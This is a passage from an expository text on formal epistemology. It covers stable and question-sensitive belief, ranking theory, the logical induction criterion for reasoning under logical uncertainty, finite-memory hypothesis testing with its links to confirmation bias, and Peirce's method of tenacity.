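Lin and Kelly's rule also has this problem, though an irrelevant coin does not affect it, because halving every possibility leaves their ratios unchanged. Suppose the traveller excludes any place less than a quarter as probable as the office. She excludes the café and the taxi but keeps the train, at 0.25. If she then distinguishes the train's two carriages, each is at 0.125, below the cut-off of 0.15, so she concludes that the umbrella is at the office. Their rule can also let her believe one proposition but not another that is at least as probable, which Leitgeb's rule never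 does. Douven and Rott suggest that we may have to accept dependence on context if we want to avoid the lottery paradox while believing everything that follows from our beliefs. If so, they think Lin and Kelly's rule offers more benefits than Leitgeb's.

Some philosophers accept that what a person believes can depend on the question she is considering. Jovićević, in *A Semantics for Weak, Question-Sensitive Belief*, develops an account of this kind, on which belief requires only weak evidence and sometimes amounts to a guess. For example, someone asked which of ten horses will win may sensibly say that she thinks the favourite will, though she gives it only a 40% chance. If that counts as belief, dependence on the question is no objection to Leitgeb, but his requirement that credence exceed one half is too strict. Jovićević also asks whether rational people must draw all the consequences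 of such beliefs. The first of Leitgeb's three assumptions is that they must.

### Ranks instead of probabilities

Wolfgang Spohn's 1988 ranking theory represents firmness of belief without using probabilities. *Belief Revision II* (Huber 2013) presents it as a solution to the problem of how to revise beliefs repeatedly as information arrives. The theory assigns each possibility a rank of 0 if a person does not disbelieve it, and a higher rank the more firmly she disbelieves it. A proposition's rank is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. She believes a proposition when its negation has a rank above 0.

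For example, the traveller might give the office rank 0, the train 1, the café 2 and the taxi 3. She then believes the umbrella is at the office. If she learns that it isn't, she deletes the office and lowers the other ranks by 1. The train now has rank 0, so she believes the umbrella is on the train.

Dividing a possibility has no effect on her other beliefs. She can give both carriages rank 1, and the train still has rank 1, because its rank is the lower of the two, not their sum. The coin makes no difference either, since every possibility can keep its rank whether the coin lands heads or tails. In a fair lottery she has no reason to rank one ticket above another, so all the tickets have rank 0 and she does not believe that any particular ticket will lose.

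Raidl and Skovgaard-Olsen (2017), in *Bridging Ranking Theory and the Stability Theory of Belief*, compare Spohn's and Leitgeb's theories by translating between ranks and probabilities. They show that every model of Leitgeb's theory corresponds to some model of Spohn's, but not the other way round. A simple version of the link, which is not their translation, relies on a person's stable propositions always forming a nested series. In the umbrella example, these are the office, the office or the train, everywhere but the taxi, and all four places. Numbering the places from 0 to 3 in the order they enter the series gives their ranks.

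Their results lead them to ask whether stability is a property of belief. Spohn's theory suggests one reason for doubt. If new information is consistent with everything the traveller believes, at least one possibility of rank 0 remains, and the remaining rank-0 possibilities are still the only ones she does not disbelieve. She therefore keeps all her beliefs, whatever ranks she started with. She needs a test only if she also has probabilities, to make sure that her beliefs and credences change in step. On this view, stability is a condition on how beliefs and credences fit together.

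Even if rational belief is not the same as confidence that stays high, such confidence would still matter, because people also need something like credences. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, stress that beliefs can be true while degrees of belief cannot, but add that degrees of belief relate to action. The traveller's ranks don't settle how much she should pay to have the train searched. The rules for ranks also don't determine whether an 11% chance of winning is small enough for her to disbelieve that a ticket will win. Spohn's theory avoids the trouble with irrelevant distinctions partly because it does not answer the question that Leitgeb's three assumptions raise.

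### Use to a reasoner with limits

Leitgeb's theory describes a logically omniscient person with exact credences. A finite reasoner lacks exact credences but may still benefit from all-or-nothing beliefs. *Belief as a Simplification of Probability, and What This Entails* presents belief as a simpler substitute for credence. The traveller can replace four numbers with the sentence "it is at the office or on the train", and stability ensures that this sentence will stay probable if she learns anything consistent with it.

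Finding out whether a belief is stable can take more work than it saves. For a short list of possibilities, the reasoner only has to sort them by probability and add up the lowest probabilities. Douven and Rott find that, in practice, comparing the three or four least probable possibilities is usually enough. But she has to find those first, and with 138 independent propositions there would be too many combinations for even Cherniak's ideal computer to search. A person can therefore apply the test only to a few possibilities she has picked out beforehand.

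The protection is also limited to new evidence, so a finite reasoner may still drop a belief that passes Leitgeb's test when further thought reveals a mistake in her reasoning. A belief that is stable in Dantas's sense is protected against further thought, but new evidence may overturn it.

A finite reasoner who did follow Leitgeb's rule could even lose beliefs by thinking. She notices possibilities one at a time, so her partition gets finer. Suppose her evidence stays fixed and at each stage she considers one more toss of a fair coin, remembering the earlier ones. After n tosses, no possibility has a probability above 1/2ⁿ. For any uncertain belief, this limit eventually falls below the probability she gives to the belief being false, and from then on the rule forbids that belief. Her uncertain beliefs would all be unstable in Dantas's sense, however resilient her credences were.

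She can avoid this by keeping her partition fixed while she works on a question. She then needs a policy for which distinctions to ignore, and Leitgeb's test doesn't provide one, because it applies only after she has chosen a partition. She can easily dismiss the coin, but the carriages are a harder case. Which carriage the umbrella might be in makes no difference to whether it is on the train, yet she will have to distinguish the carriages if she wants to tell the railway where to look.

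## How should confidence change when only the reasoning advances?

Someone who has never looked up the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi might reasonably be 10% sure that it is a 7. If she calculates the digit, her credence should go to 0 or 1, although she has observed nothing new. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call her initial uncertainty logical, to distinguish it from empirical uncertainty about things like a coin toss.

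The laws of probability require logical omniscience, so they do not allow logical uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, an ideal Bayesian is as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is just as strict. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together are certain to lose her money. Credences that break those laws expose her to Dutch books, and many philosophers conclude that such credences are irrational. But suppose the digit is a 7, and for 10 cents she sells a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy the ticket and be certain of winning 90 cents. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that she doesn't. By this standard, it is irrational to be unsure of any mathematical fact.

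### Credences for someone who is still calculating

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker conditions for reasoners with limits. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. In chess, for example, both players can see the whole board, so if one becomes more confident of winning during ten minutes of silent thought, only her calculations have changed.

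In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), Ian Hacking relaxed the rule that nobody may be surer of A than of something A implies. In his version, the rule applies only to implications the person knows about. This permits the 10% credence in the digit, but also a credence of 90%. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals don't settle what credence a person should have while she suspects an implication but hasn't proved it.

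Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal came from a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein then showed that general relativity predicts the drift, so the drift seems to be strong evidence for relativity. But the astronomers were already certain of it, so conditionalizing on it could not change their credence in anything. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, which builds on Garber's treatment, Jeffrey describes it as the problem of "new explanation of common knowledge".

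Garber answered that scientists learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the drift. He treated that claim as a sentence with its own credence. Suppose an astronomer gives the theory a credence of 0.2. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it implies the drift if the theory is true, and a 10% chance if the theory is false. When she learns that it does imply the drift, her credence in the theory rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 0.6.

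Garber's reasoner still has to know all the logic of "and", "or" and "not". His proposal also does little to restrict the figures of 60% and 10%. A fuller theory would have to explain which credences are reasonable before the reasoner has the proof.

### Credences as prices

Logical induction, the theory of Garrabrant and colleagues, weakens the Dutch book argument so that a limited reasoner can pass the test. It has three components:

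- A market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on each day. A price of 0.3 means that anyone can buy or sell, for 30 cents, a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are the reasoner's credences.
- A deductive process produces a growing list of theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
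- A trader is a program that places orders each day after seeing the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader's holdings have a value in each "world", which is a way of making sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds still possible on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The trader then risks only a fixed sum but might gain any amount. A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

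Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then. From that day on, each new share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market.

A trader can also exploit a market without buying shares in a theorem. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. The trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the trader can keep making this purchase, its gains have no limit.

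The bookmaker who knows one digit of pi is no longer a problem, because the criterion allows a single gain of 90 cents and rules out only mistakes that an efficient program could keep profiting from.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the same result more briefly. The proof gives an algorithm that does the following on day n.

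1. It takes the first n traders from a list that contains every efficiently computable trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than its budget in any world still open.
3. It combines the copies into one "supertrader", in which trader k with budget b has weight 2 to the power −(k + b).
4. It searches for prices at which the supertrader's orders for that day would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

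Such prices exist because the orders are continuous. Suppose there is only one sentence. If the supertrader would buy it at a low price and sell it at a high one, then at some price in between it would do neither. If it would buy at every price, the algorithm can set the price at or near $1, where buying gains almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices also exist for many sentences at once.

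The supertrader's total gain is therefore less than $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, some copy of it could too. The supertrader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's gains, while all the other copies together could cost it at most $2. Its gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

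Proofs affect prices through the traders' budgets, since the last step of the algorithm does not use the list of theorems. A trader that has bought shares in an unproved sentence might still lose what it paid, which limits how much more it can buy. Once the sentence is proved, the trader can no longer lose that money, so it can buy more, which pushes the price up.

### Prices that settle

The following theorems hold for every logical inductor over a consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can list. The deductive process must eventually rule out exactly the worlds that are inconsistent with the theory.

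The first theorem is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could keep buying a share at the lower price and selling it at the higher one, gaining at least 20 cents each time without ever owning more than one share. A logical inductor's prices always converge, whereas an ideal Bayesian's credences converge with probability 1 according to her own probabilities.

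The limits are also coherent, meaning they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. Every theorem has limit 1, and every sentence the theory refutes has limit 0. If the theory proves that two sentences are not both true, the limit for "one or the other" is the sum of their limits.

Convergence is close to stable belief in Dantas's sense, but a converging price may never stop changing. Suppose the inductor counts as believing a sentence when its price is above 0.9. If the price's limit is above 0.9, the belief is stable, and if the limit is below 0.9, the inductor eventually stops believing the sentence for good. But if the limit is exactly 0.9, the price may keep crossing 0.9 forever. In principle, choosing the threshold at random between 0.85 and 0.95 avoids this problem, because there are only countably many sentences, so with probability 1 none of their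 prices has that threshold as its limit. With any threshold in that range, every theorem will be a stable belief.

If an efficient program lists sentences φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on, all of them theorems, then a logical inductor's price for φn on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. It is a stronger requirement than reaching the right price for each theorem in the limit, which a reasoner could do by keeping the price at 0 until a proof arrives.

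"Logical Induction" gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The theory can't prove this for all inputs at once, but each case can be proved by running the program. The inductor becomes confident about input n by day n, possibly long before the run on that input ends. If the day-n price of the claim about input n were below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 10 cents.

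Another theorem, persistence of knowledge, shows that this confidence lasts. Suppose an efficiently computable program also produces probabilities p1, p2, p3 and so on, and the difference between pn and the limit price of φn shrinks to zero. Then, for any margin, once n is large enough, the price of φn stays within that margin of pn from day n onward. If the sentences are all theorems, each pn can be 1. So, for large enough n, the inductor is nearly certain of φn by day n and remains so, even though the proof may still be far off.

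### A far digit of pi

Persistence doesn't cover the digits of pi, because the limit for each sentence about a digit is 0 or 1, and working out which may take too long. A different theorem applies. Let φn be the sentence "digit Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. The sentence is short, but Ack grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full.

Suppose that one in ten of the digits at these places is a 7, and that the same proportion holds in any infinite selection of them that traders could pick out efficiently, even using the market's prices. Then the price of φn on day n approaches 0.1. Nobody has proved that pi's digits behave this way, but no evidence suggests otherwise. The theorem holds for any efficiently computable sequence of provable or refutable sentences that appears random to the traders in this way.

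The price of a sentence φn far along the series may start at 0, because the algorithm gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences each day. By day n, the price is close to 0.1. If the inductor kept pricing such sentences at 5 cents, a trader could buy a thousand shares over time for $50, and about a hundred of them would pay $1 each.

The price of φn may stay near 0.1 for an extremely long time. A partial calculation might show that the digit is odd, which would make 0.2 a sensible price, though no theorem guarantees that the price of this particular sentence will move there. Once the deductive process works out the digit, the price approaches 1 if the digit is 7 and 0 otherwise.

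### Expecting to learn

Before the calculation, the inductor can assign probability 0.1 to a later price of 1 and 0.9 to a later price of 0. The expected later price is therefore 0.1, the same as the present price. This resembles the martingale property of an ideal Bayesian's credences, but here the price changes through deduction.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version for theories that can describe computations. A function f assigns each day n a later day f(n), and computing f(n) must take time at most polynomial in f(n). For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ1, φ2, ..., the difference between the inductor's price for φn on day n and its expectation that day of φn's price on day f(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The difference may still be large for any finite number of sentences, so the result doesn't limit how far the price of any one sentence can move.

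A related theorem, which they call self-trust, resembles van Fraassen's principle of Reflection. Roughly, the inductor's present credence in φ, given that its later credence will be above p, is at least about p. More exactly, for efficiently computable sentences φn,

Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ) − εₙ,

where the error εn shrinks to zero. Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φn counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. In is 0 if the price of φn on day f(n) is at most pn, 1 if that price is at least pn + δn, and in between it rises in a straight line. The thresholds pn may depend continuously on the prices so far, and an efficiently computable program must supply the positive numbers δn.

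The gradual rise is necessary because some sentences are about their own prices. Let φn be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the inductor learned that the price will be at least 0.5, it should conclude that φn is false, not that it is at least 50% likely. With a gradual threshold, the inductor never has to condition on exactly whether the price will be below 0.5.

Self-trust concerns the inductor's current expectations about its later prices. It does not imply that those prices will be more accurate on any particular day.

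### Sentences that no proof will settle

Let C again be the sentence that no proof from Peano's axioms ends in a contradiction. If the axioms are true, they neither prove nor refute C. The reasoner that completes arithmetic accepts C or "not C", whichever comes first in its list. The table compares that reasoner with a logical inductor over Peano Arithmetic.

| Peano's axioms... | Reasoner that completes its theory | Logical inductor |
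|---|---|---|
| prove the sentence | keeps it | price approaches 1 |
| refute the sentence | discards it | price approaches 0 |
| do neither | settles on yes or no, sometimes because of the order of its list | price settles strictly between 0 and 1 |

Garrabrant and colleagues call the result in the last row non-dogmatism. To prove it, they imagine a trader that starts with $1. It spends 50 cents on one share of C if the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another if it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price approached 0, the trader would keep buying shares without ever spending more than $1. The axioms never refute C, so there is always a world in which every share is worth $1. The trader's possible gains would therefore be unlimited, and it would exploit the market. A trader that sells shares in the same way prevents the price from approaching 1.

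These gains remain only possible, because the deductive process will never settle the bets by proving C. A critic could ask why a reasoner should fear losses it will never have to pay. The answer depends on whether one treats the worlds as real possibilities for the reasoner or only as a way of keeping accounts. If only settled bets counted, the trader's argument would give no reason to keep the price of C away from 0.

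It is also not obvious that the inductor should stay uncertain about C. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Yet its credence in C, the claim that no contradiction has a proof of any length, stays below 1 in the limit. Haim Gaifman's work from 1964 suggests that a reasoner should approach certainty in a generalisation as it sees more and more instances, with none left out. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that no computable method can do this for all such generalisations and also have coherent credences in the limit.

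The reasoner that believes Bn until it proves An does better than the inductor on some of these sentences. If we read Bn as "An has no proof", some of the true Bn are unprovable in Peano Arithmetic, since otherwise we could decide which An are provable by searching through its proofs. The reasoner eventually settles on all the true Bn, while the inductor remains unsure of those its theory can't prove. But the reasoner has no coherent credences about the rest of arithmetic, and it is as confident of a Bn it will give up tomorrow as of one it will keep forever.

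A logical inductor also depends on arbitrary choices. The criterion doesn't determine the limit price for C, which can depend on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. That price is less extreme than the probability given by the reasoner with the list, but not necessarily better supported.

### Guarantees without dates

None of these theorems gives a date by which a price will be close to its limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for theories that can describe computations, there is no computable deadline after which the price of every theorem will stay within a chosen distance of 1. So an inductor, like a reasoner with all-or-nothing beliefs, has no general way to tell that its opinion is final. If such deadlines were computable, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price ever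 misses a deadline. This would work because, by non-dogmatism, the price of an unprovable sentence must miss the deadline for some distance.

The criterion also does not constrain prices over any finite stretch of days. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices to 0 on day 23, or make them random for a million days, and leave the other days unchanged. Pollock's objection to judging a reasoner only by its limit therefore applies here too. Non-dogmatism is also a condition on limits, so an inductor may be certain of something false for a while.

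The algorithm is far too slow to use. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, the algorithm finds prices by trying one set of numbers after another and sets budgets by going through combinations of truth values for the traded sentences. With 138 independent sentences, Cherniak's ideal computer could not finish even one such budget. The algorithm also has no way to select the questions worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction, which has served as a theoretical model for practical methods.

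*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty and gives a possible use for it in games between programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, tries to prove that its opponent will cooperate. If its proof search is limited, it either finds a proof within the limit or doesn't. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the opponent will cooperate" and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

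*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a similar betting test to a language model's credences at a single moment, which the logical induction criterion leaves unconstrained. For a finite set of propositions, the test measures the largest profit a trader could guarantee by buying and selling at most one share in total. For example, if a model gives credence 0.6 to both a proposition and its negation, a trader can sell half a share of each for a total of 60 cents. Exactly one of them is true, so the trader pays out 50 cents and keeps 10. The test also requires a model to give the same credence when a question is reworded. It measures incoherence without taking a limit, but the tester has to know the logical relations among the propositions in advance.

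## What does a fixed limit on memory do to stable belief?

Dantas's finite reasoners are less limited than real ones, because their stores can grow forever and their update rule can use an inference number that rises without limit. This number acts as a clock, but keeping track of it takes more memory as it grows.

Suppose a reasoner has neither advantage. It has a fixed number of bits of memory, its input stays the same, it has no stage number to consult, and its rule leaves nothing to chance. With b bits, its memory has at most 2ᵇ possible states, so within 2ᵇ steps it must return to a state it has been in before. Each state determines the next, so from then on the reasoner repeats the same cycle of states for ever. Its stable beliefs are the sentences that are in the store throughout the cycle. (This argument is not from Dantas.)

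For example, a reasoner might have room for three sentences. It always keeps "today is 1 May" and uses the other two places to cycle through four tautologies, T1 to T4, replacing the older of the two each time. Those places hold T1 and T2, then T2 and T3, then T3 and T4, then T4 and T1, and then T1 and T2 again. The date is its only stable belief, although every tautology keeps coming back.

A reasoner whose memory holds at most three sentences can't have four stable beliefs, because at some stage all four would have to be in memory together. In general, a reasoner can't have more stable beliefs than its fixed limit allows, so it can't stably believe all of the infinitely many tautologies. Dantas's classical reasoner could do so only because its memory kept growing.

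If a reasoner has a fixed limit on memory, an observer with more memory can in principle find out which of its beliefs are stable by running it until a state recurs and then inspecting the cycle. But a reasoner with 100 bits of memory might take 2¹⁰⁰ steps to repeat a state, which is about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

### Two coins and a few memory states

New evidence can break the cycle, because the next state then depends on what the reasoner observes. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well a reasoner with a fixed memory can use an endless supply of evidence. The reasoner has m memory states and must decide between two hypotheses, each of which assigns known probabilities to the observations. After each observation, a fixed rule, which may involve chance, selects the next state, and each state has an answer attached. The aim is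 to minimize the long-run probability of a wrong answer.

If the hypotheses start out equally probable, the error can't be less than

1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

Here γ (gamma) measures how informative the observations can be. An observation's likelihood ratio is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and γ is the largest such ratio divided by the smallest. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. The ratio is 1.5 for heads and 1/1.5 for tails, so γ is 2.25. The least possible error is then 40% with two memory states, about 16.5% with five and about 1.7% with eleven. An ideal Bayesian would, with probability 1, converge to certainty about the right answer.

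A reasoner with limited memory has to use its states well. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz point out in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* that storing observations in order wastes a great deal of memory. A reasoner that stores its last ten tosses needs 1,024 states, and if it decides by majority, it is wrong about 27% of the time.

A simple counter shows where the formula comes from. It moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, as far as the ends allow. In the long run, it must cross from state 3 to state 4 as often as from 4 to 3. For the crossings to balance, the counter must spend 1.5 times as long in state 4 as in state 3 if the coin favours heads, and the reverse if it favours tails. So being in state 4 instead of state 3 multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 2.25.

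No rule can improve on this. An upward crossing is at most as telling as the largest likelihood ratio, and a downward crossing at most as telling as the smallest, so neighbouring states can differ by a factor of at most γ. The lowest and highest of m states can therefore differ by at most γ^(m−1). Let a be the long-run error if the coin favours heads, and b the error if it favours tails. The two answers can't differ in evidential weight by more than the two extreme states do, so

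(1 − a)/a × (1 − b)/b ≤ γ^(m−1).

The average of a and b is lowest when they are equal. The odds of being right are then at most γ^((m−1)/2) to 1, as the formula requires. (This argument covers rules that can take the reasoner from any state to any other. Hellman and Cover's result covers the rest.)

The inequality also implies that a reasoner may do best to ignore its evidence. Suppose it has four memory states and starts 95% sure that the coin favours heads, which is odds of 19 to 1. Then γ³ is about 11.4, less than 19, so no way of using the tosses is better than always answering "heads". A fifth state makes the tosses useful, but reduces the error only from 5% to 4.9%.

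### Why the best rules seldom leave the extreme states

The counter fully separates its highest state from its lowest, but it spends much of its time in between, where its evidence is weaker. With five states, it is wrong 27.5% of the time. It can reduce this error by leaving the two extreme states less readily. *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata* (Samaniego, 1975) describes the automata that Hellman and Cover designed for such problems as moving only between neighbouring states and using chance only at the extremes. The table gives the long-run error for five states and the same two coins.

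| Chance of leaving an extreme state after a contrary toss | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.49% |
| 1 in 10 | 18.63% |
| 1 in 100 | 16.73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.52% |
| 0 | 30.77% |

Making the reasoner less likely to leave either extreme state doesn't change the balance between the two, but it reduces the share of time spent in the middle. The error therefore approaches the bound of 16.49% but never reaches it, because the reasoner still spends some time in the middle as long as it can leave the extremes. If it never leaves an extreme state, its final answer depends only on which end it reached first. Starting from the middle, it can reach an end in as few as two tosses, and its final answer is wrong almost a third of the time.

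A reasoner that leaves one time in a thousand keeps a right answer for about 20,000 tosses on average, and a wrong one for about 4,000. But it will change its mind infinitely often, so it never settles on either answer. The reasoner that gets stuck does settle, but has nearly twice the error.

The best rate of leaving depends on the number of tosses. If both reasoners must stop after 100 tosses, the one that leaves one time in a thousand is still wrong about 30% of the time, because it has seldom had a chance to correct its first answer. The other, which leaves one time in ten, is wrong about 19% of the time.

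### What a clock or a source of chance adds

Hellman and Cover's bound assumes that the rule doesn't change over time. According to Berg and colleagues, Thomas Cover had already described a changing rule in 1969 that needs only four states for its error to approach zero.

One such scheme, not necessarily Cover's own, uses four states to record the current answer and whether every toss so far in the present block has matched the side being checked for. For each length k, the reasoner checks 2ᵏ blocks of k tosses for all heads and another 2ᵏ for all tails. It answers "heads" if a block checked for heads is all heads, "tails" if a block checked for tails is all tails, and otherwise keeps its answer. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the expected number of successful heads checks at length k is 2ᵏ × 0.6ᵏ, or 1.2ᵏ, which grows without limit. The expected number for tails is 0.8ᵏ, which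 adds up to only 4 over all lengths. So, with probability 1, the misleading blocks eventually stop and the reasoner settles on the truth.

The reasoner has to keep track of which block it is in and its position in that block, which takes unlimited memory as the blocks get longer. Berg and colleagues say this is why Hellman and Cover studied fixed rules. The stage number in Dantas's update rule is the same kind of clock. A reasoner that can consult it could check all proofs of up to n symbols at stage n, and so stably believe B7 exactly when A7 has no proof, even with room for only one sentence. Without the stage number, and with a fixed amount of working space, it could check only finitely many proofs.

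Acting at random can also reduce the memory a reasoner needs. Suppose a coin lands tails either once in a hundred tosses or once in a million. A reasoner with two states can switch to "once in a hundred" whenever it sees tails, and switch back after each heads with a probability of one in 10,000. It is wrong about 1% of the time. Without randomness, it would have to count the heads since the last tails, which takes about 400 states for the same accuracy. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that this saving has no upper limit. For any number of states, there are problems on which every non-random rule with that many states does hardly better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right.

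Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits lets a deterministic rule do better than the best randomized rule without those bits, however large the original memory is. That number depends on the problem, and Berg and colleagues show that the required multiple of the original number of states can grow without limit as one coin's bias becomes more extreme. They also note that a reasoner with no outside source of randomness could extract random bits from its observations, but would then have to store them.

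### First impressions and lasting disagreement

Economists have used the same kind of model to explain human errors. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, argues that confirmation bias and the polarization of opinion can result from the best possible use of a limited memory. Wilson's 2003 working paper of the same title sets out the simplest case. An agent must decide which of two equally probable hypotheses is true. In each period, it has to choose with a small probability η, and it gains 1 if it chooses correctly. If it does not have to choose yet, it receives another signal, which points to the truth with a probability ρ above one half. The agent has N memory states and cannot tell how many periods have passed.

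As η shrinks towards zero, the best rule becomes almost the same as the sticky counter. The agent starts in the middle, moves one state at a time, and leaves the extreme states with a probability that also approaches zero, but more slowly than η. It will therefore almost certainly have crossed from one extreme to the other before it has to choose. Its chance of choosing correctly approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N−1)).

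With five states and signals that are right 60% of the time, this is 83.5%, the same as in Hellman and Cover's problem. But here an exactly optimal rule exists for every η, because the agent will have to choose at some point.

The agent is also rational in another sense. Wilson treats it as a team, with a new player in charge of each memory state in each period, and proves that no player could gain by being the only one to depart from the optimal rule. The proof requires the chance of having to choose to be the same in every period. If the agent knew the final date, its memory state could contain information about how much time was left, and breaking the rule might then be better.

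Each state also has a matching credence. Ordered from the strongest evidence for "low" to the strongest for "high", the five states have credences in "high" of about 16%, 31%, 50%, 69% and 84%. One high signal takes the agent from 50% to 69%, whereas a Bayesian with full memory would go to 60%. Wilson uses this to explain why people are overconfident after a little evidence. They are also underconfident after a lot of it, because the agent can never get above 84%.

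The order of the signals also matters. If two high signals come before four low ones, the first two take the agent to the top state, where it will almost certainly ignore the rest, leaving its credence in "high" at 84%. If the four low signals come first, it ends up at 16%. A Bayesian would be at 31% either way. Wilson proves that, over any fixed number of periods, early signals have too much influence if η is small enough. For a fixed η, the opposite holds after enough signals, because the agent's starting state no longer matters but the latest signals still do.

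Wilson applies the model to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave the same studies on capital punishment to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it. Nearly all of the supporters became surer that it deters crime, while the opponents became surer that it doesn't. Suppose one agent starts in state 2 and another in state 4, and both receive the signals low, high, high, low. The first agent drops to state 1 at once and stays there. The second goes down to 3, up to 4 and 5, and then ignores the last signal. Balanced evidence has moved their credences from 31% and 69% to 16% and 84%. Two of the six possible orders of two high and two low signals move both agents to opposite extremes like this. In the other four, one agent moves to its nearer extreme and the other ends where it began.

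Each disagreement of this kind eventually ends, because both agents sometimes leave their extremes, but new disagreements keep arising. If the agents leave their extremes independently and very rarely, each is wrong about 16.5% of the time, so they disagree about 27.5% of the time, no matter how much evidence they share.

### How much of this applies to people?

The experiment fits another explanation at least as well. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) describe people who interpret an ambiguous signal in light of what they already believe, then update on the interpretation as if it were the evidence. This also produces confirmation bias and polarization. Wilson's agents agree about which conclusion each report supports and differ only in whether they act on it. But in the passage Wilson quotes, Lord, Ross and Lepper's explanation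 is that people interpret flaws in the opposing evidence as signs that they were right all along.

An agent with no memory can also become biased. Jehiel and Steiner (2021), in *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints*, consider such an agent, who looks at a signal and either acts on it or discards it and draws another. She can still choose which signals to act on, and in their examples her best policy produces confirmation bias and gives rare events too much weight.

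Wilson's explanation also works only if memory has very few states for each question, because the biases become very unlikely as the number of states grows. Human memory seems larger than that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a later estimate of about four, but even one item can have many possible values. Someone who could remember a single digit from 0 to 9 would have ten states, enough to reduce the error for the 60% and 40% coins to about 2.5%.

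Memory becomes a serious constraint when each piece of evidence is weak. If one coin lands heads 51% of the time and the other 49%, the lowest possible error rate with ten memory states is about 41%. People also have to divide their memory among thousands of questions. Wilson's model treats the number of states as given, so it does not determine how many a person should devote to a particular question, such as capital punishment.

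Some of the results also depend on the agent expecting a long series of signals. As η approaches zero, an agent with more than two kinds of signal ignores all but the strongest for each side. If it might have to choose soon, it shouldn't wait for such strong evidence. It may even do best to settle permanently. In the 2014 *Supplement* to the article, Wilson gives an example with three memory states in which a single high signal should take the agent to a state it never leaves, so no later evidence changes its belief. This can happen when high signals are much stronger evidence than low ones and the chance of having to choose is not too small.

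## When may a finite reasoner keep a belief without checking its reasons again?

A person can keep all their beliefs by refusing to reconsider any of them. Peirce called this the method of tenacity in his 1877 essay *The Fixation of Belief*. Someone who follows it picks an answer they like, keeps repeating it to themselves and avoids anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies turned him against free trade.

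Peirce objected that hardly anyone can keep a belief by avoiding whatever might change it. Unless a man lives as a hermit, he will meet people who disagree with him, and in some saner moment he will suspect that their opinions are as good as his own. Peirce did not object that the method is irrational, because he thought that people inquire only to get rid of doubt, and that a firm belief satisfies them whether or not it is true. If a man managed to keep his opinions this way all his life, Peirce could not see what there was to say against him.

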